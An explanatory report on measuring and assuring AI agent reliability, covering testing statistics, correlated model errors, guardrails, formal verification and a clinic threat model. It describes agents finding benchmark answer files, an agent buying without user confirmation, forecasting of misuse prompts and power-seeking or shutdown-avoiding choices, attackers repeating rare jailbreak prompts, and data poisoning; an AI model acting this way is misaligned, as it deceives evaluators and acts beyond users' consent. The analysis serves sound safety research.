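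In earlier versions of the GAIA tests, agents could sometimes find the answers. The Princeton team discovered that agents had access to a file containing the correct answer, and that some went straight to websites that hosted the benchmark. For the final version, the team removed the answers from the file and blocked common sites.

Two benchmarks with one scaffold each cover only a small part of what people ask agents to do. The same model could score quite differently with another scaffold. Setting the temperature to zero may also make agents look more consistent than they would be at the settings their users choose. The newest model in the study dates from May 2026, and Princeton had not yet tested Claude Opus 4.8 when it updated its results.

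Other researchers have chosen similar measures, which suggests some agreement about what to measure but doesn't confirm the Princeton results. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) also tests agents with repeated runs, reworded instructions and tool failures, and warns that an agent may be consistent in ideal conditions but brittle when conditions change. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) adopts the Princeton study's robustness formulas.

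It is also unclear how well the scores predict problems in real use. Rabanser and colleagues argue that their measures could have given early warning of three incidents, including one in which OpenAI's Operator agent bought something without the user's confirmation. But they matched the incidents to the measures afterwards and did not run their tests on the systems involved.

### Would a more capable agent be reliable anyway?

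An agent that never failed would be perfectly consistent and would be right to report full confidence every time. Measuring reliability separately might therefore seem redundant, since developers could keep improving accuracy instead.

The mathematics partly supports this objection for consistency. An agent with average accuracy a must have an outcome consistency of at least (2a − 1)², which is 0.36 at 80% accuracy, 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%. In Princeton's results, the four most accurate agents also have the four highest outcome consistency scores, from 0.81 to 0.87. The predictability score also depends partly on accuracy. GPT-5.5 was 79.5% accurate on τ-bench and scored 0.844 for predictability. It would have scored about 0.837 by claiming 79.5% confidence on every task.

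Rabanser and colleagues reply that the argument holds only when accuracy is nearly perfect, which current agents haven't achieved on realistic tasks. They expect this to continue because researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve. Their results also show that equally accurate agents can differ in reliability. Two of the agents each solved about 50% of tasks, but one had an outcome consistency of 0.67 and the other 0.55. The less consistent agent handled rephrased instructions better, scoring 0.96 against 0.87, so a buyer would have to decide which weakness mattered more.

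Discrimination matters most when a person can check only some of the work. Suppose the clinic's assistant handled 99% of emails correctly and made about 500 mistakes a year. The supplier might have it send the receptionist the 20% of emails it was least confident about. If the assistant's discrimination were only 0.54, she would check 10,000 emails a year and see only slightly more than 100 of the 500 mistakes.

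## How low a failure rate can testing show?

Rabanser and colleagues could not turn their scores into failure rates. The clinic's supplier is better placed to measure one because it has a written boundary and a year of emails, and can decide what counts as a mistake. It still has to work out how many test emails the assistant must handle correctly before anyone can claim that it fails on fewer than one email in a thousand.

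### Sampling from real use

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) explains why engineers assign probabilities to software failures even though these failures are systematic. A program is either right or wrong for a given input, but the outside world supplies inputs in an unpredictable order, so failures occur at random times. The failure rate therefore depends on the inputs as well as the program.

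Engineers who want to measure that rate draw their tests at random from the operational profile. The software engineer John Musa did much to popularise this approach. The supplier could pick 3,000 of last year's 50,000 emails at random, give each one to the assistant with a copy of the calendar as it stood on the day the email arrived, and check the result. A tester who invents awkward emails will probably find more faults, but can't convert them into a rate without knowing how often patients write such emails.

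Bloomfield and Rushby call this kind of testing very demanding, even for a target of one failure in a thousand. The test setup has to reproduce the real environment, and the sample has to match the profile of real use. The test oracle, the person or program that decides whether each test passed, has to be right. If the supplier's oracle misses half the assistant's mistakes, the true failure rate will be twice the measured one.

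### When no test fails

Suppose the assistant mishandles each email with an unknown probability p, and the tests are independent. It passes one test with probability 1 − p and n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. An assistant that fails 1% of the time has a 37% chance of passing 100 tests, so passing 100 tests is weak evidence that the failure rate is below 1%. The same assistant has only about a 5% chance of passing 300.

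Engineers often accept a 5% risk of being misled in this way. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean run:

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Failure-free testing needed | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1 failure in 1,000 emails | About 3,000 emails | 15 working days at the clinic |
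| At most 1 failure in 100,000 emails | About 300,000 emails | 6 years at the clinic |
| At most 1 failure in a billion hours | About 3 billion hours | 340,000 years of continuous running |

"95% confidence" means that if the failure rate were above the bound, fewer than one in twenty such test runs would be free of failures. It is easy to misread as a 95% chance that the failure rate is below the bound.

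If the assistant fails one of the 3,000 tests, the bound rises from 0.10% to 0.16%, and with two failures it rises to 0.21%. The supplier will want to fix the fault and continue testing. But the repaired assistant is a different system, and the fix may have broken something else, so strictly speaking the count starts again from zero.

A good overall figure can also hide a poorly tested group. If 2% of the clinic's emails come from patients who have just had surgery, a random sample of 3,000 contains about 60 of them. Even if the assistant handles all 60 correctly, the test shows only that it fails at most about 5% of the time for these patients, who have the most to lose from a mistake.

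According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends this kind of testing for validating software at SIL 4, the standard's most demanding level, but acknowledges that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way. The amount of testing required depends on which column of the SIL table applies. Demonstrating SIL 4 takes about 30,000 failure-free tests for an emergency function that rarely has to act, and about 34,000 years of failure-free operation for a function in continuous use.

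### The limits described in 1993

Butler and Finelli of NASA studied software for systems such as aircraft controls. They set a target of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than one failure in a billion hours. A system that just met this target would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. Testing ten copies at once would cut the average wait to about 114,000 years, and Butler and Finelli thought budgets would rarely allow more than ten copies.

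They also considered whether engineers could show sooner that a program meets the flight target by fixing faults as they found them and extrapolating the improvement. In one experiment, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. A line fitted to the data suggested that engineers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the target. But each remaining fault caused failures less often than the one before, and the last of the 23 would have taken more than 300,000 years to find. For the other five programs in the experiment, finding the last fault would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

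Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion after also considering other kinds of evidence, such as a developer's record with similar products. They found that combining such evidence with a long failure-free test justifies more confidence, but not dramatically more. In their view, better statistics can't solve the problem because the evidence is missing. Engineers might build a system that reliable and not know it until people had used it for a very long time.

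Aviation authorities dealt with this by requiring good development practice instead of a measured software failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini thought such practice provided far less assurance than was needed. They preferred to design the rest of the system so that no software has to be that reliable. Under British nuclear guidance, for instance, engineers could never assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, so a power station needed separate protection as well.

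Later writers often cited Littlewood and Strigini for a fixed limit of about one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. In their 20-year retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they deny having set one. They say that how low a failure rate testing can show depends on the system and on how much testing somebody can pay for. They also note that faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible, so the bigger worry is whether the simulation and the oracle can be trusted.

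The clinic's supplier can run its tests faster on those computers. If each test takes ten seconds and 100 tests run side by side, 300,000 tests take a little over eight hours. But if a person needs a minute to check each result, the checking takes 5,000 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work. The supplier could have another language model do the checking, but would then have to find out how many mistakes that model misses.

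### What a general model adds

The developer of a general model has a harder task than the engineers of 1993, who knew what their software was for. Without an operational profile, the developer can't draw a representative sample, and the failure rate measured on one mix of tasks may be very different from the rate on another, as in the earlier example of the two offices.

Requests to a model are also less independent than the formula assumes. Developers often expand their tests by rewording a few original requests. If the supplier turns 300 emails into 3,000 by rewording each one ten times, and the assistant tends to get all ten versions right or all ten wrong, the test provides little more evidence than the original 300 emails would, and the bound is closer to 1% than to 0.1%. Failures can also cluster in use. If the clinic sends a reminder with the date "3/4" and hundreds of patients quote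 it in their replies, the assistant may misread the date in all of them on the same morning.

Pan and colleagues found signs of bunching in California's records of self-driving cars. At Pony AI, the number of times cars left autonomous mode each month varied about three times as much as it would have if the events had been independent and followed a smooth trend. An analyst who ignores this extra variation will report a failure rate with too much certainty.

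Model updates limit how much evidence can accumulate about any one version. The clinic receives 3,000 emails in three weeks, which is probably soon enough to learn something about the current model. It would need six years to receive 300,000, and the developer will have replaced the model long before then.

The method fails against adversaries because they don't choose their inputs at random. A prompt that ordinary users wouldn't write once in a million requests has almost no effect on the measured failure rate, but an attacker who finds it can use it repeatedly. The prompt doesn't have to work every time. If it gets a forbidden answer once in a thousand attempts, an attacker who sends it 3,000 times has a 95% chance of getting at least one, by the same calculation that gives the zero-failure bound.

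A model with 98% accuracy on a benchmark failed on 2% of that benchmark's questions, but people sometimes treat the 2% as its failure rate in everyday use. Benchmark designers usually choose questions to separate strong models from weak ones, and rarely in proportion to what users ask. A model could therefore fail more or less often in everyday use than on the benchmark. The score also leaves out how serious each mistake was.

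Benchmarks are also small. If a model answers all 500 questions on a test correctly, the bound is about 0.6%, and it holds only for requests like those 500. At a failure rate just below this bound, a service that handles a billion requests a day would fail nearly six million times a day.

### Making each test count for more

Engineers have several ways to learn more from a limited number of tests. Each replaces some testing with an assumption.

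**Accelerated testing** means provoking failures sooner than normal use would. Pan and colleagues describe three forms for AI. Testers can run more tasks per day, give the system harder or corrupted inputs, or disrupt its surroundings, for example by making its tools fail.

Running tasks faster is the safest form of accelerated testing, if the speed doesn't affect the result. Butler and Finelli calculated that about 16 months of such testing could verify even their flight target for a system that receives one input a day, if engineers could test each input in a tenth of a second. They added that real-time systems such as flight controls gain nothing from this because they already receive ten or more inputs a second.

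Using harder inputs to estimate the ordinary failure rate requires a stronger assumption about how difficulty affects failure. A manufacturer can test a component in an oven and estimate its life at room temperature because engineers know how heat speeds up many kinds of ageing. Nobody knows a comparable law for how spelling errors in emails affect an assistant's failure rate. If the assistant fails on 8% of emails full of errors, the supplier has found a weakness but can't calculate how often the assistant fails on ordinary emails. Pan and colleagues therefore recommend tests with harder inputs for studying how a system degrades and whether its safeguards detect the problem and recover.

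**Combinatorial testing** covers many combinations of conditions with few tests. Suppose five things about an email might matter, such as its language and date format, and each has four possible values. There are 1,024 combinations, but a well-chosen set of 16 emails includes every pair of values. Those 16 emails therefore include the conditions for any failure caused by one of these values or by two together. They may miss a failure that needs three values at once, or one that depends on something the supplier didn't list. A language model may also pass a test once and fail it the next time, so each email needs several runs. The result measures coverage and doesn't give a failure rate.

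**Importance sampling** estimates the overall failure rate by including more of the cases testers expect to go wrong, then correcting for this in the calculation. Suppose an AI assistant handles a clinic's emails, 1% of which mention a symptom, and it mishandles 2% of those. A random sample of 3,000 emails would contain about 30 that mention a symptom, and more likely than not the assistant would handle all 30 correctly. Testers could instead use all 500 such emails from last year, plus 2,500 others, and expect about ten failures among the 500. Because these emails are only 1% of the total, a 2% failure rate among them adds 0.02 percentage points to the overall failure rate.

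The correction works only if the testers know the true share of each kind of email and have guessed correctly which kinds are likely to cause failures. A single unexpected failure among the 2,500 other emails would add about 0.04 percentage points to the estimated failure rate, twice as much as the ten expected failures combined.

**Bayesian methods** start from what people already believe about a system and update that belief with test results. They give the probability that the failure rate is below some figure, which is what most people want to know. In a simple version, the supplier treats its earlier experience as b tests without failure and adds n new ones, which gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about 3/(b + n). If the previous version of the assistant passed 3,000 tests and the supplier counts half of them as evidence about the new version, it needs only 1,500 new tests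 to claim a failure rate of at most one in a thousand. But the supplier can't determine from the tests whether half was the right fraction.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe a more ambitious use. Someone who knows only that a system has run for n hours without failure should expect only a 50% chance that it will run for another n hours without failure. But someone who was already 95% confident that the system contains no faults can expect it to run for another 10n hours without failure. Engineers could therefore deploy a few copies after a modest test, then use each year of successful operation to justify deploying more copies the next year.

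But most of the confidence in that argument comes from the starting belief. A person who is 95% sure that a system has no faults already thinks it has at most a 5% chance of ever failing because of one. Engineers can try to justify such a belief about conventional software by examining its design, but Bloomfield and Rushby consider it infeasible to understand current AI well enough to do this. If a language model visibly makes mistakes, nobody can start out 95% sure that it makes none.

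### Forecasting failures nobody has seen

A developer may test a model on a thousand requests before release and then receive billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method intended to forecast some of the rare behaviors that such a small test could miss. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, and they tested the method on the company's Claude models.

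A model's answers to the same prompt vary, so a prompt that appears harmless may produce a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. This chance is called the prompt's elicitation probability. An ordinary test records only whether one answer was bad, but the elicitation probability also shows how close the prompt came to producing one. The highest elicitation probability is likely to be greater in a larger set of prompts, and researchers found that this increase often follows a regular pattern.

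The pattern comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. If p is the elicitation probability at the edge of the worst 1 in n prompts, the method assumes that −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. In this invented example, the factor is 0.8:

| Number of prompts (n) | −ln p | Chance that the worst prompt succeeds | Source |
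|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1 in 22,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 8 | 1 in 3,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 6.4 | 1 in 600 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 5.1 | 1 in 170 | Forecast |

The method fits a line to the ten highest values in the test. Jones and colleagues compared it with a simpler method that fits a log-normal curve to all the values, so the many ordinary prompts have more influence.

The researchers tested for misuse with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, they had a version of Claude trained only to be helpful write 100,000 prompts asking for instructions. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these prompts and compared them with the results on much larger sets. In most of these tests, they calculated the probability that a model would produce one particular harmful sentence or keyword, which takes much less computation than generating thousands of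 answers.

The researchers also tested for misaligned actions. They had Claude write 100,000 system prompts for various jobs, then measured how often a model given each prompt would choose multiple-choice answers such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown.

The table gives average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

| What the researchers forecast | Extreme-value method | Log-normal method |
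|---|---|---|
| Misuse: highest probability for any prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse: share of prompts above a set probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Misuse: chance of at least one harmful output, from 1,000 test prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned actions: highest probability, when no test prompt exceeded 50% | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Misaligned actions: share of system prompts above 50% | 1.05 | 4.10 |

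The extreme-value method did better in every row, but its errors could still be large. For the highest misuse probability, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Since the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average, though mostly for very small probabilities. When forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is. The extreme-value method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method.

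In a smaller test, the researchers generated actual answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. The method correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time in 75% of cases. The test took at least a million answers, with 100 or more for each of 10,000 prompts.

Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and later prompts come from the same source, and that attackers don't adapt to the model. They suggest building test sets from past use or a small trial release, which helps with ordinary users but not with an attacker who studies the model's refusals and tries something new. They extrapolated by a factor of at most 1,000. Going from a thousand test prompts to a billion requests would require a factor of a million, and they could not check whether the line stays straight that far.

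### Testing one application on its own traffic

The clinic's supplier avoids some of these problems because its emails already provide an operational profile. If the assistant handles 3,000 randomly chosen emails correctly, the supplier can claim a failure rate of at most one in a thousand for emails like last year's, or up to 50 mistakes a year. Checking the results at a minute each takes about 50 hours, which is manageable for a small company.

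Patients wrote the old emails to a receptionist, and they may write differently to a machine. They also can't answer the assistant's questions, so a test on old emails covers only the first message of a conversation. To fill these gaps, the supplier could run a trial for a few weeks in which the assistant drafts its actions and the receptionist decides what to do. But a trial in June would miss the winter flu season, which old emails can cover, so the supplier needs both kinds of test.

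Even a year of email is too little to test for the worst hazards. The clinic gets about 500 emails a year that mention a symptom. To show that the assistant mishandles no more than one in a thousand of these, the supplier would need 3,000, which is six years' worth. The supplier could pool emails from several clinics or write new ones, if it has reason to think they resemble those the clinic's patients will send.

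The supplier can also require less reliability from the assistant, as Littlewood and Strigini advised for software in general. Suppose the clinic wants no more than one wrong cancellation in 10,000 emails. Testing the assistant alone would take about 30,000 tests without a failure. If the receptionist confirms every cancellation and catches nine in ten wrong ones, the assistant can propose a wrong cancellation in one of every 1,000 emails and still meet the target, which takes only 3,000 tests to show. The supplier would also have to measure what share of wrong cancellations she catches, using the kinds of mistakes the assistant actually makes.

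## Do backups and independent checks help when models make the same mistakes?

The clinic can accept a less reliable assistant if the receptionist catches most of its wrong cancellations. Her time costs money, so the supplier might have a second language model review the cancellations instead. Engineers call this redundancy, which means having more than one way to do a job in case one fails. A single point of failure is a part whose failure can cause a hazard by itself, and McDermid and colleagues describe designing systems without any.

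Redundancy is much less useful if the parts fail together. If a flood knocks out two pumps, that is a common-cause failure. Two computers that run the same faulty program have a common-mode failure, because they fail in the same way at the same time.

### The arithmetic of a shared cause

If two checks each miss 1% of an assistant's errors, and they miss errors independently, one error in 10,000 (1% × 1%) gets past both checks.

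Now suppose a tenth of each check's misses have a shared cause that defeats both checks. This cause accounts for 0.1% of all errors. Each check misses another 0.9% independently, so together they miss:

0.1% + 0.9% × 0.9% ≈ 0.11%

If each check misses 1% of errors, and 0.1% of errors get past every check because of a shared weakness, two checks together would miss about eleven errors in 10,000. One check alone would miss a hundred, so the second is well worth having. A third check with the same weakness would hardly help, because the 0.1% would get past it too. Three fully independent checks would miss only one error in a million.

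The supplier can't easily find out which case it is in. Bloomfield and Rushby consider it infeasible to confirm through testing that two systems fail independently, for the same reason that testing can't show a very low failure rate. Tests can give modest confidence that failures are independent, or show that they aren't.

### Twenty-seven programs for one job

Engineers try to avoid shared faults by building each version of a system differently, which is called design diversity. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, and the system takes a majority vote of the results. The idea was attractive because each version could be less reliable than a single program would need to be, and someone suggested buying programs by mail order from hobbyists.

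In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and told them not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of another, thoroughly tested program.

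Of the 27 programs the students wrote, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests, including six that never failed. If the programs had failed independently at those rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 of the million tests. They did so on 1,255, including two tests on which eight programs failed.

A preliminary analysis found that about half the faults appeared in two or more programs. Four students, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different result when a computer rounds numbers. The common faults all involved programs from both universities, so a shared teacher can't explain them. Knight and Leveson thought that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone.

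Knight and Leveson tested only one small problem, and most of their student programmers had little professional experience. Supporters of N-version programming replied that better development practice could make failures independent. Knight and Leveson claimed only that the method may be less reliable than predicted by a calculation that assumes independent failures, not that it never works.

### Errors that language models share

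Extra versions of a program used to be expensive, but a language model can write them cheaply. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models solve 224 problems in five programming languages. They discarded programs that failed basic tests, then took votes among groups of three or five of the remaining programs.

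| Programs voting | Average reliability | Share of the gain expected from independent failures | The same share when one model wrote all the programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | | |
| 3 | 0.90 | 43% | 27% |
| 5 | 0.91 | 44% | 24% |

Using different models helped more than changing the programming language, and rewording the prompt made little difference. No combination beat the best single model. The most reliable pair of models, which included GPT-OSS, scored 0.97, while GPT-OSS scored 0.98 by itself.

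The calculation of the expected gain assumes that every test is equally hard, so some of the shortfall may come from tests that are hard for any program. A clinic that uses two models would still have a problem, because both can fail on the same hard email. Programs can also fail different tests because of the same mistake. For one problem, 34 faulty programs had 16 different patterns of failed tests, but most of the programs contained the same mistake. The study did not include the largest models available.

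The clinic's supplier is more interested in answers than in code. If it asks two models for a date and raises an alarm whenever they disagree, an error goes undetected only when both give the same wrong date. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

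| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing among wrong answers | Added if both models came from one company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% | 6.6 points |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% | 2.2 points |

On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a base architecture added another 7.6 points. In a third test, 20 models rated how well applicants' résumés fitted various jobs. Their errors were also correlated, but the effect of coming from the same company was too small to distinguish from chance.

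More accurate models tended to make more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. On Helm, a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy was associated with about 5.5 points more agreement, more than the effect of sharing a company. A supplier that picks the two most accurate models may therefore get less diversity than it expects.

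Models from different companies can also make the same mistakes. One model from Google and one from Writer, another AI company, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) explains that a vendor's name is weak evidence of independence because companies train on overlapping public text, sometimes derive their models from the same base, and test them on the same benchmarks. The paper recommends remeasuring the correlation between models whenever one of them changes.

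Newer studies confirm that models share errors but differ on how much the developer matters. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found a small effect among 15 models. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.53 within a family and 0.46 across families on a mix of benchmarks, and 0.40 and 0.38 on a harder benchmark. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined rough numerical estimates by 15 small models and found no detectable difference between pairs within a family and other pairs. The average correlation was 0.83, or about 0.65 by measures that give less weight to extreme cases.

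Even a correlation between pairs doesn't show how often every model fails at once. Suppose three models each get two of four questions wrong:

| | Model A is wrong on | Model B is wrong on | Model C is wrong on | All three are wrong on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 1 and 4 | Question 1 |
| Case 2 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 2 and 3 | No question |

In both cases, every pair of models shares exactly one error. But in case 1, no vote among the three can get question 1 right.

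Chen measured this kind of joint failure with 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A calculation from the correlations between pairs of models had predicted about 2%. The result is based on 17 problems, so the true share could plausibly be between 3% and 8%.

A majority vote can also be wrong when some models answer correctly. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. A majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

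These results are a reason to keep the receptionist. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, whereas the correlation between human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3. However, that comparison doesn't show how often a person would share a model's mistakes. The receptionist may also approve a long list without reading it.

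### Guardrails and judges built on the same model

Developers often add guardrails, which are filters or checks outside the main model. One might screen users' requests and another the model's replies. An attacker would then have to get past the two filters as well as the model's own training to refuse harmful requests.

If all three layers use the same base model, they may all misinterpret the same wording. McDermid and colleagues suggest that analysis of common-mode failures could help assess how strong guardrails are. The clinic's supplier could start by listing what the assistant and its guardrail share. If both use the same rented model, they may both read "3/4" as 4 March, and one outage at the developer would stop them both. Switching the guardrail to another company's model would keep one developer's outage from stopping both, and might prevent the shared date error. But if neither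 model has the reason for the patient's appointment, both may still approve a cancellation that a doctor would question.

Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together. They conclude that engineers can't simply multiply the agents' separate reliabilities the way the calculation with two independent checks does.

The same problem affects models that grade other models' work. Kim and colleagues used the most accurate model from each company or architecture as a judge and counted an answer as correct if it matched the judge's own answer. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves because they accepted wrong answers that they shared, and they overrated some models from their own company even more. They underrated more accurate models because they rejected correct answers to questions they had got wrong.

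A supplier that tests its assistant with such a judge may therefore underestimate the assistant's failure rate. Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating each judge against known correct answers for each model it grades. The supplier would need people to check a random sample of emails, including ones the judge approved, because those contain the mistakes it missed.

### Checks of a different kind

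An ordinary program can be a better check than another language model because it works differently. Suppose a patient asks to cancel her visit on "3/4", meaning 3 April, and the assistant proposes to cancel a visit on 4 March. If her only visit is on 3 April, the calendar software can look this up and reject the cancellation, no matter how many language models misread the date. This only works if the software has the facts it needs. If she had asked for a new visit on "3/4" and both days were free, the software would have no way to determine which day she meant.

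Programs can check some outputs much more thoroughly than others:

| Output | What a program can check | What it can't check |
|---|---|---|
| A new booking | The patient is registered, the clinic is open and the time is free | Whether the patient wanted that day |
| Program code | With a type checker, that the code doesn't use, say, a date where it needs a patient number | Whether the program does what its users need |
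| A mathematical proof | With a proof checker, that each step follows from the rules | Whether the theorem expresses the intended question |
| A summary | Every date in it also appears in the original | Whether it leaves out something important |
| A reply to a worried patient | It includes the emergency telephone number | Whether the patient needs help immediately |

A good check requires someone to define a correct result precisely enough for a program to recognise it. This is easy for a free calendar slot but very hard for good advice. People often ask general chatbots for advice and summaries, so rules can cover only part of what these chatbots produce. Permissions can also limit an agent's actions, as the next section explains.

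### A simple controller as a backup

A backup can do less than the main system if it can keep people safe. In the Simplex architecture, a complex controller normally runs the system, while a monitor checks that a much simpler controller could still bring the system to safety. If that is about to become impossible, the simple controller takes over.

Bloomfield and Rushby give the similar example of an unmanned aircraft that must stay within a permitted area. An AI system flies the aircraft, but conventional navigation software detects when it is about to leave the area, and a conventional guidance system turns it back. Engineers can show, without trusting the AI, that the aircraft will stay inside as long as the conventional systems work and leave enough room to turn.

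A nuclear power station usually has several such layers. An operational system runs the plant, and a limitation system intervenes when needed to keep it within safe limits while it continues to produce power. If that fails, a shutdown system stops the reactor. Engineers rely on the shutdown system for the final guarantee of safety, but the limitation system makes expensive emergency shutdowns less frequent.

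These designs depend on a safe fallback. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two different programs and turned the signals red whenever their outputs differed. It didn't have to determine which program was right, because a stopped train is usually safe. The clinic could similarly keep a patient's visit and alert the receptionist when a check fails. But if a patient writes at night about severe chest pain, leaving the email until morning is not safe. A general chatbot can abstain, but this can also be dangerous if someone urgently needs help.

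A backup also needs its own reliable view of the situation. If a car's safety monitor uses the same picture of the road as the AI that drives it, neither will detect a pedestrian missing from that picture. More sensors don't always solve this. An Uber test car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018 had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Bloomfield and Rushby report that the car first detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash. Its software then kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and never determined where she was going.

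A separate emergency brake with its own conventional sensors would not depend on the AI's view of its surroundings. But Bloomfield and Rushby point out that braking can't prevent every kind of accident.

### What a mathematical proof can guarantee

Tests show how a program behaves on the inputs tried. Formal verification proves mathematically that a program meets a written specification for every input the specification covers.

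Engineers can use formal verification on the software around a language model. For example, they could prove that a clinic's calendar tool never cancels a post-surgery visit without the receptionist's confirmation, whatever commands the model sends. They don't need to understand the model to do this. The proof assumes that the calendar correctly records which visits follow surgery, that the computer runs the program as written, and that nothing else can change the calendar.

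Formal verification can also work for code that a language model writes. The model can write both a program and a proof that the program meets its specification. A small conventional proof checker then rejects the proof if it is invalid, so the guarantee doesn't depend on how often the model makes mistakes. This guarantee is much stronger than one based on a vote among several models, which may share a mistake.

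However, the specification may be wrong. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* notes that a group of models of any size still judges a program against a specification that it did not write and cannot question. A proof has the same limit, because it only shows that the program meets the specification. If the specification says "cancel the visit when the patient asks", a verified program will cancel the visit even when the patient has chest pain.

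A proof about a general model's open-ended answers would be far harder, because nobody has a complete and precise specification of a good answer to every possible question. Researchers can prove narrower properties of neural networks, such as robustness, which here means that small changes to an image won't change how a network classifies it. Bloomfield and Rushby say that these methods have worked only for relatively simple systems, and not, for example, for a self-driving car's object detection system. A robust network can also be dangerously inaccurate, for example if it mistakes a stop sign for an advertisement and keeps doing so when the light changes slightly.

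### The case for "guaranteed safe AI"

Some researchers hope to extend proofs to much more capable AI, an approach called "guaranteed safe AI". Their proposals combine a mathematical model of how an AI system's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks whether the system meets the specification. The result could be a proof that harm can't happen within the modelled world, or an upper limit on its probability.

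Advocates of safety proofs argue that tests can't rule out rare disasters, especially if a capable system behaves differently after release, while a proof can cover situations nobody has tried. They also expect AI to do much of the work of modeling the world and finding the proofs. People would not have to trust that AI if a simple, well-understood program checked its proofs, but they would still need to judge whether the model of the world was accurate.

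Bloomfield and Rushby call these proposals speculative. They doubt that engineers can understand current AI well enough, so they prefer to surround it with simpler systems that limit the damage. They also warn that even valid automated reasoning can reach false conclusions from bad premises, and that computation time can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

Advocates can answer part of this criticism by verifying each proposed action instead of the whole neural network, which is close to what Bloomfield and Rushby recommend for the aircraft. It is harder to say how much of the world anyone can model accurately. For an aircraft in a fixed area, engineers need to know its position, its speed, the wind and how tightly it can turn. For a chatbot that gives medical advice, they would need to predict which readers would respond to a reassuring answer by staying at home when they should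 call an ambulance.

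## Which security techniques work when the model itself can be misled?

Backups and checks mostly protect against accidents. Attackers search for inputs that get past these defenses, so security engineers begin by working out who might attack a system and how.

### A threat model for the clinic

*What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) defines a threat model as a description of the possible attackers, their capabilities and their aims. Engineers usually also include the assets, the entry points through which an attacker can reach them, and the trust boundaries, where information or a request passes from a less trusted party to one with more authority.

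AI systems tend to involve many parties. Rescorla counts five in software that transcribes medical visits: the patient, the health care provider, the transcription company, the model's developer and the company that stores the records. The clinic's patients likewise depend on several companies, although they chose only the clinic.

The supplier has already listed the assets, such as patients' records, in its operating boundary. The attackers might include the stranger who poses as a patient, or a fraudster who collects personal data. The supplier could list the entry points like this:

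| Entry point | Who could use it | What they could affect |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming emails | Anyone who knows the address | Whatever the assistant can read or change |
| Notes attached to visits | Patients, if the assistant copies their words into the calendar | The same, perhaps weeks later, when the assistant reads the notes again |
| The rented model | Its developer, or someone who has planted material in its training data | All of the assistant's decisions |
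| The supplier's passwords and updates | A thief or a dishonest employee | Every clinic that uses the assistant |

Training data may seem too vast for anyone to tamper with, but Rescorla cites an experiment in which 250 planted examples were enough.

A trust boundary separates the inbox from the model, because anyone can write to the inbox while the model can change the calendar. Engineers have had much more success defending a second boundary, between the model and the calendar, where ordinary software can still block a command.

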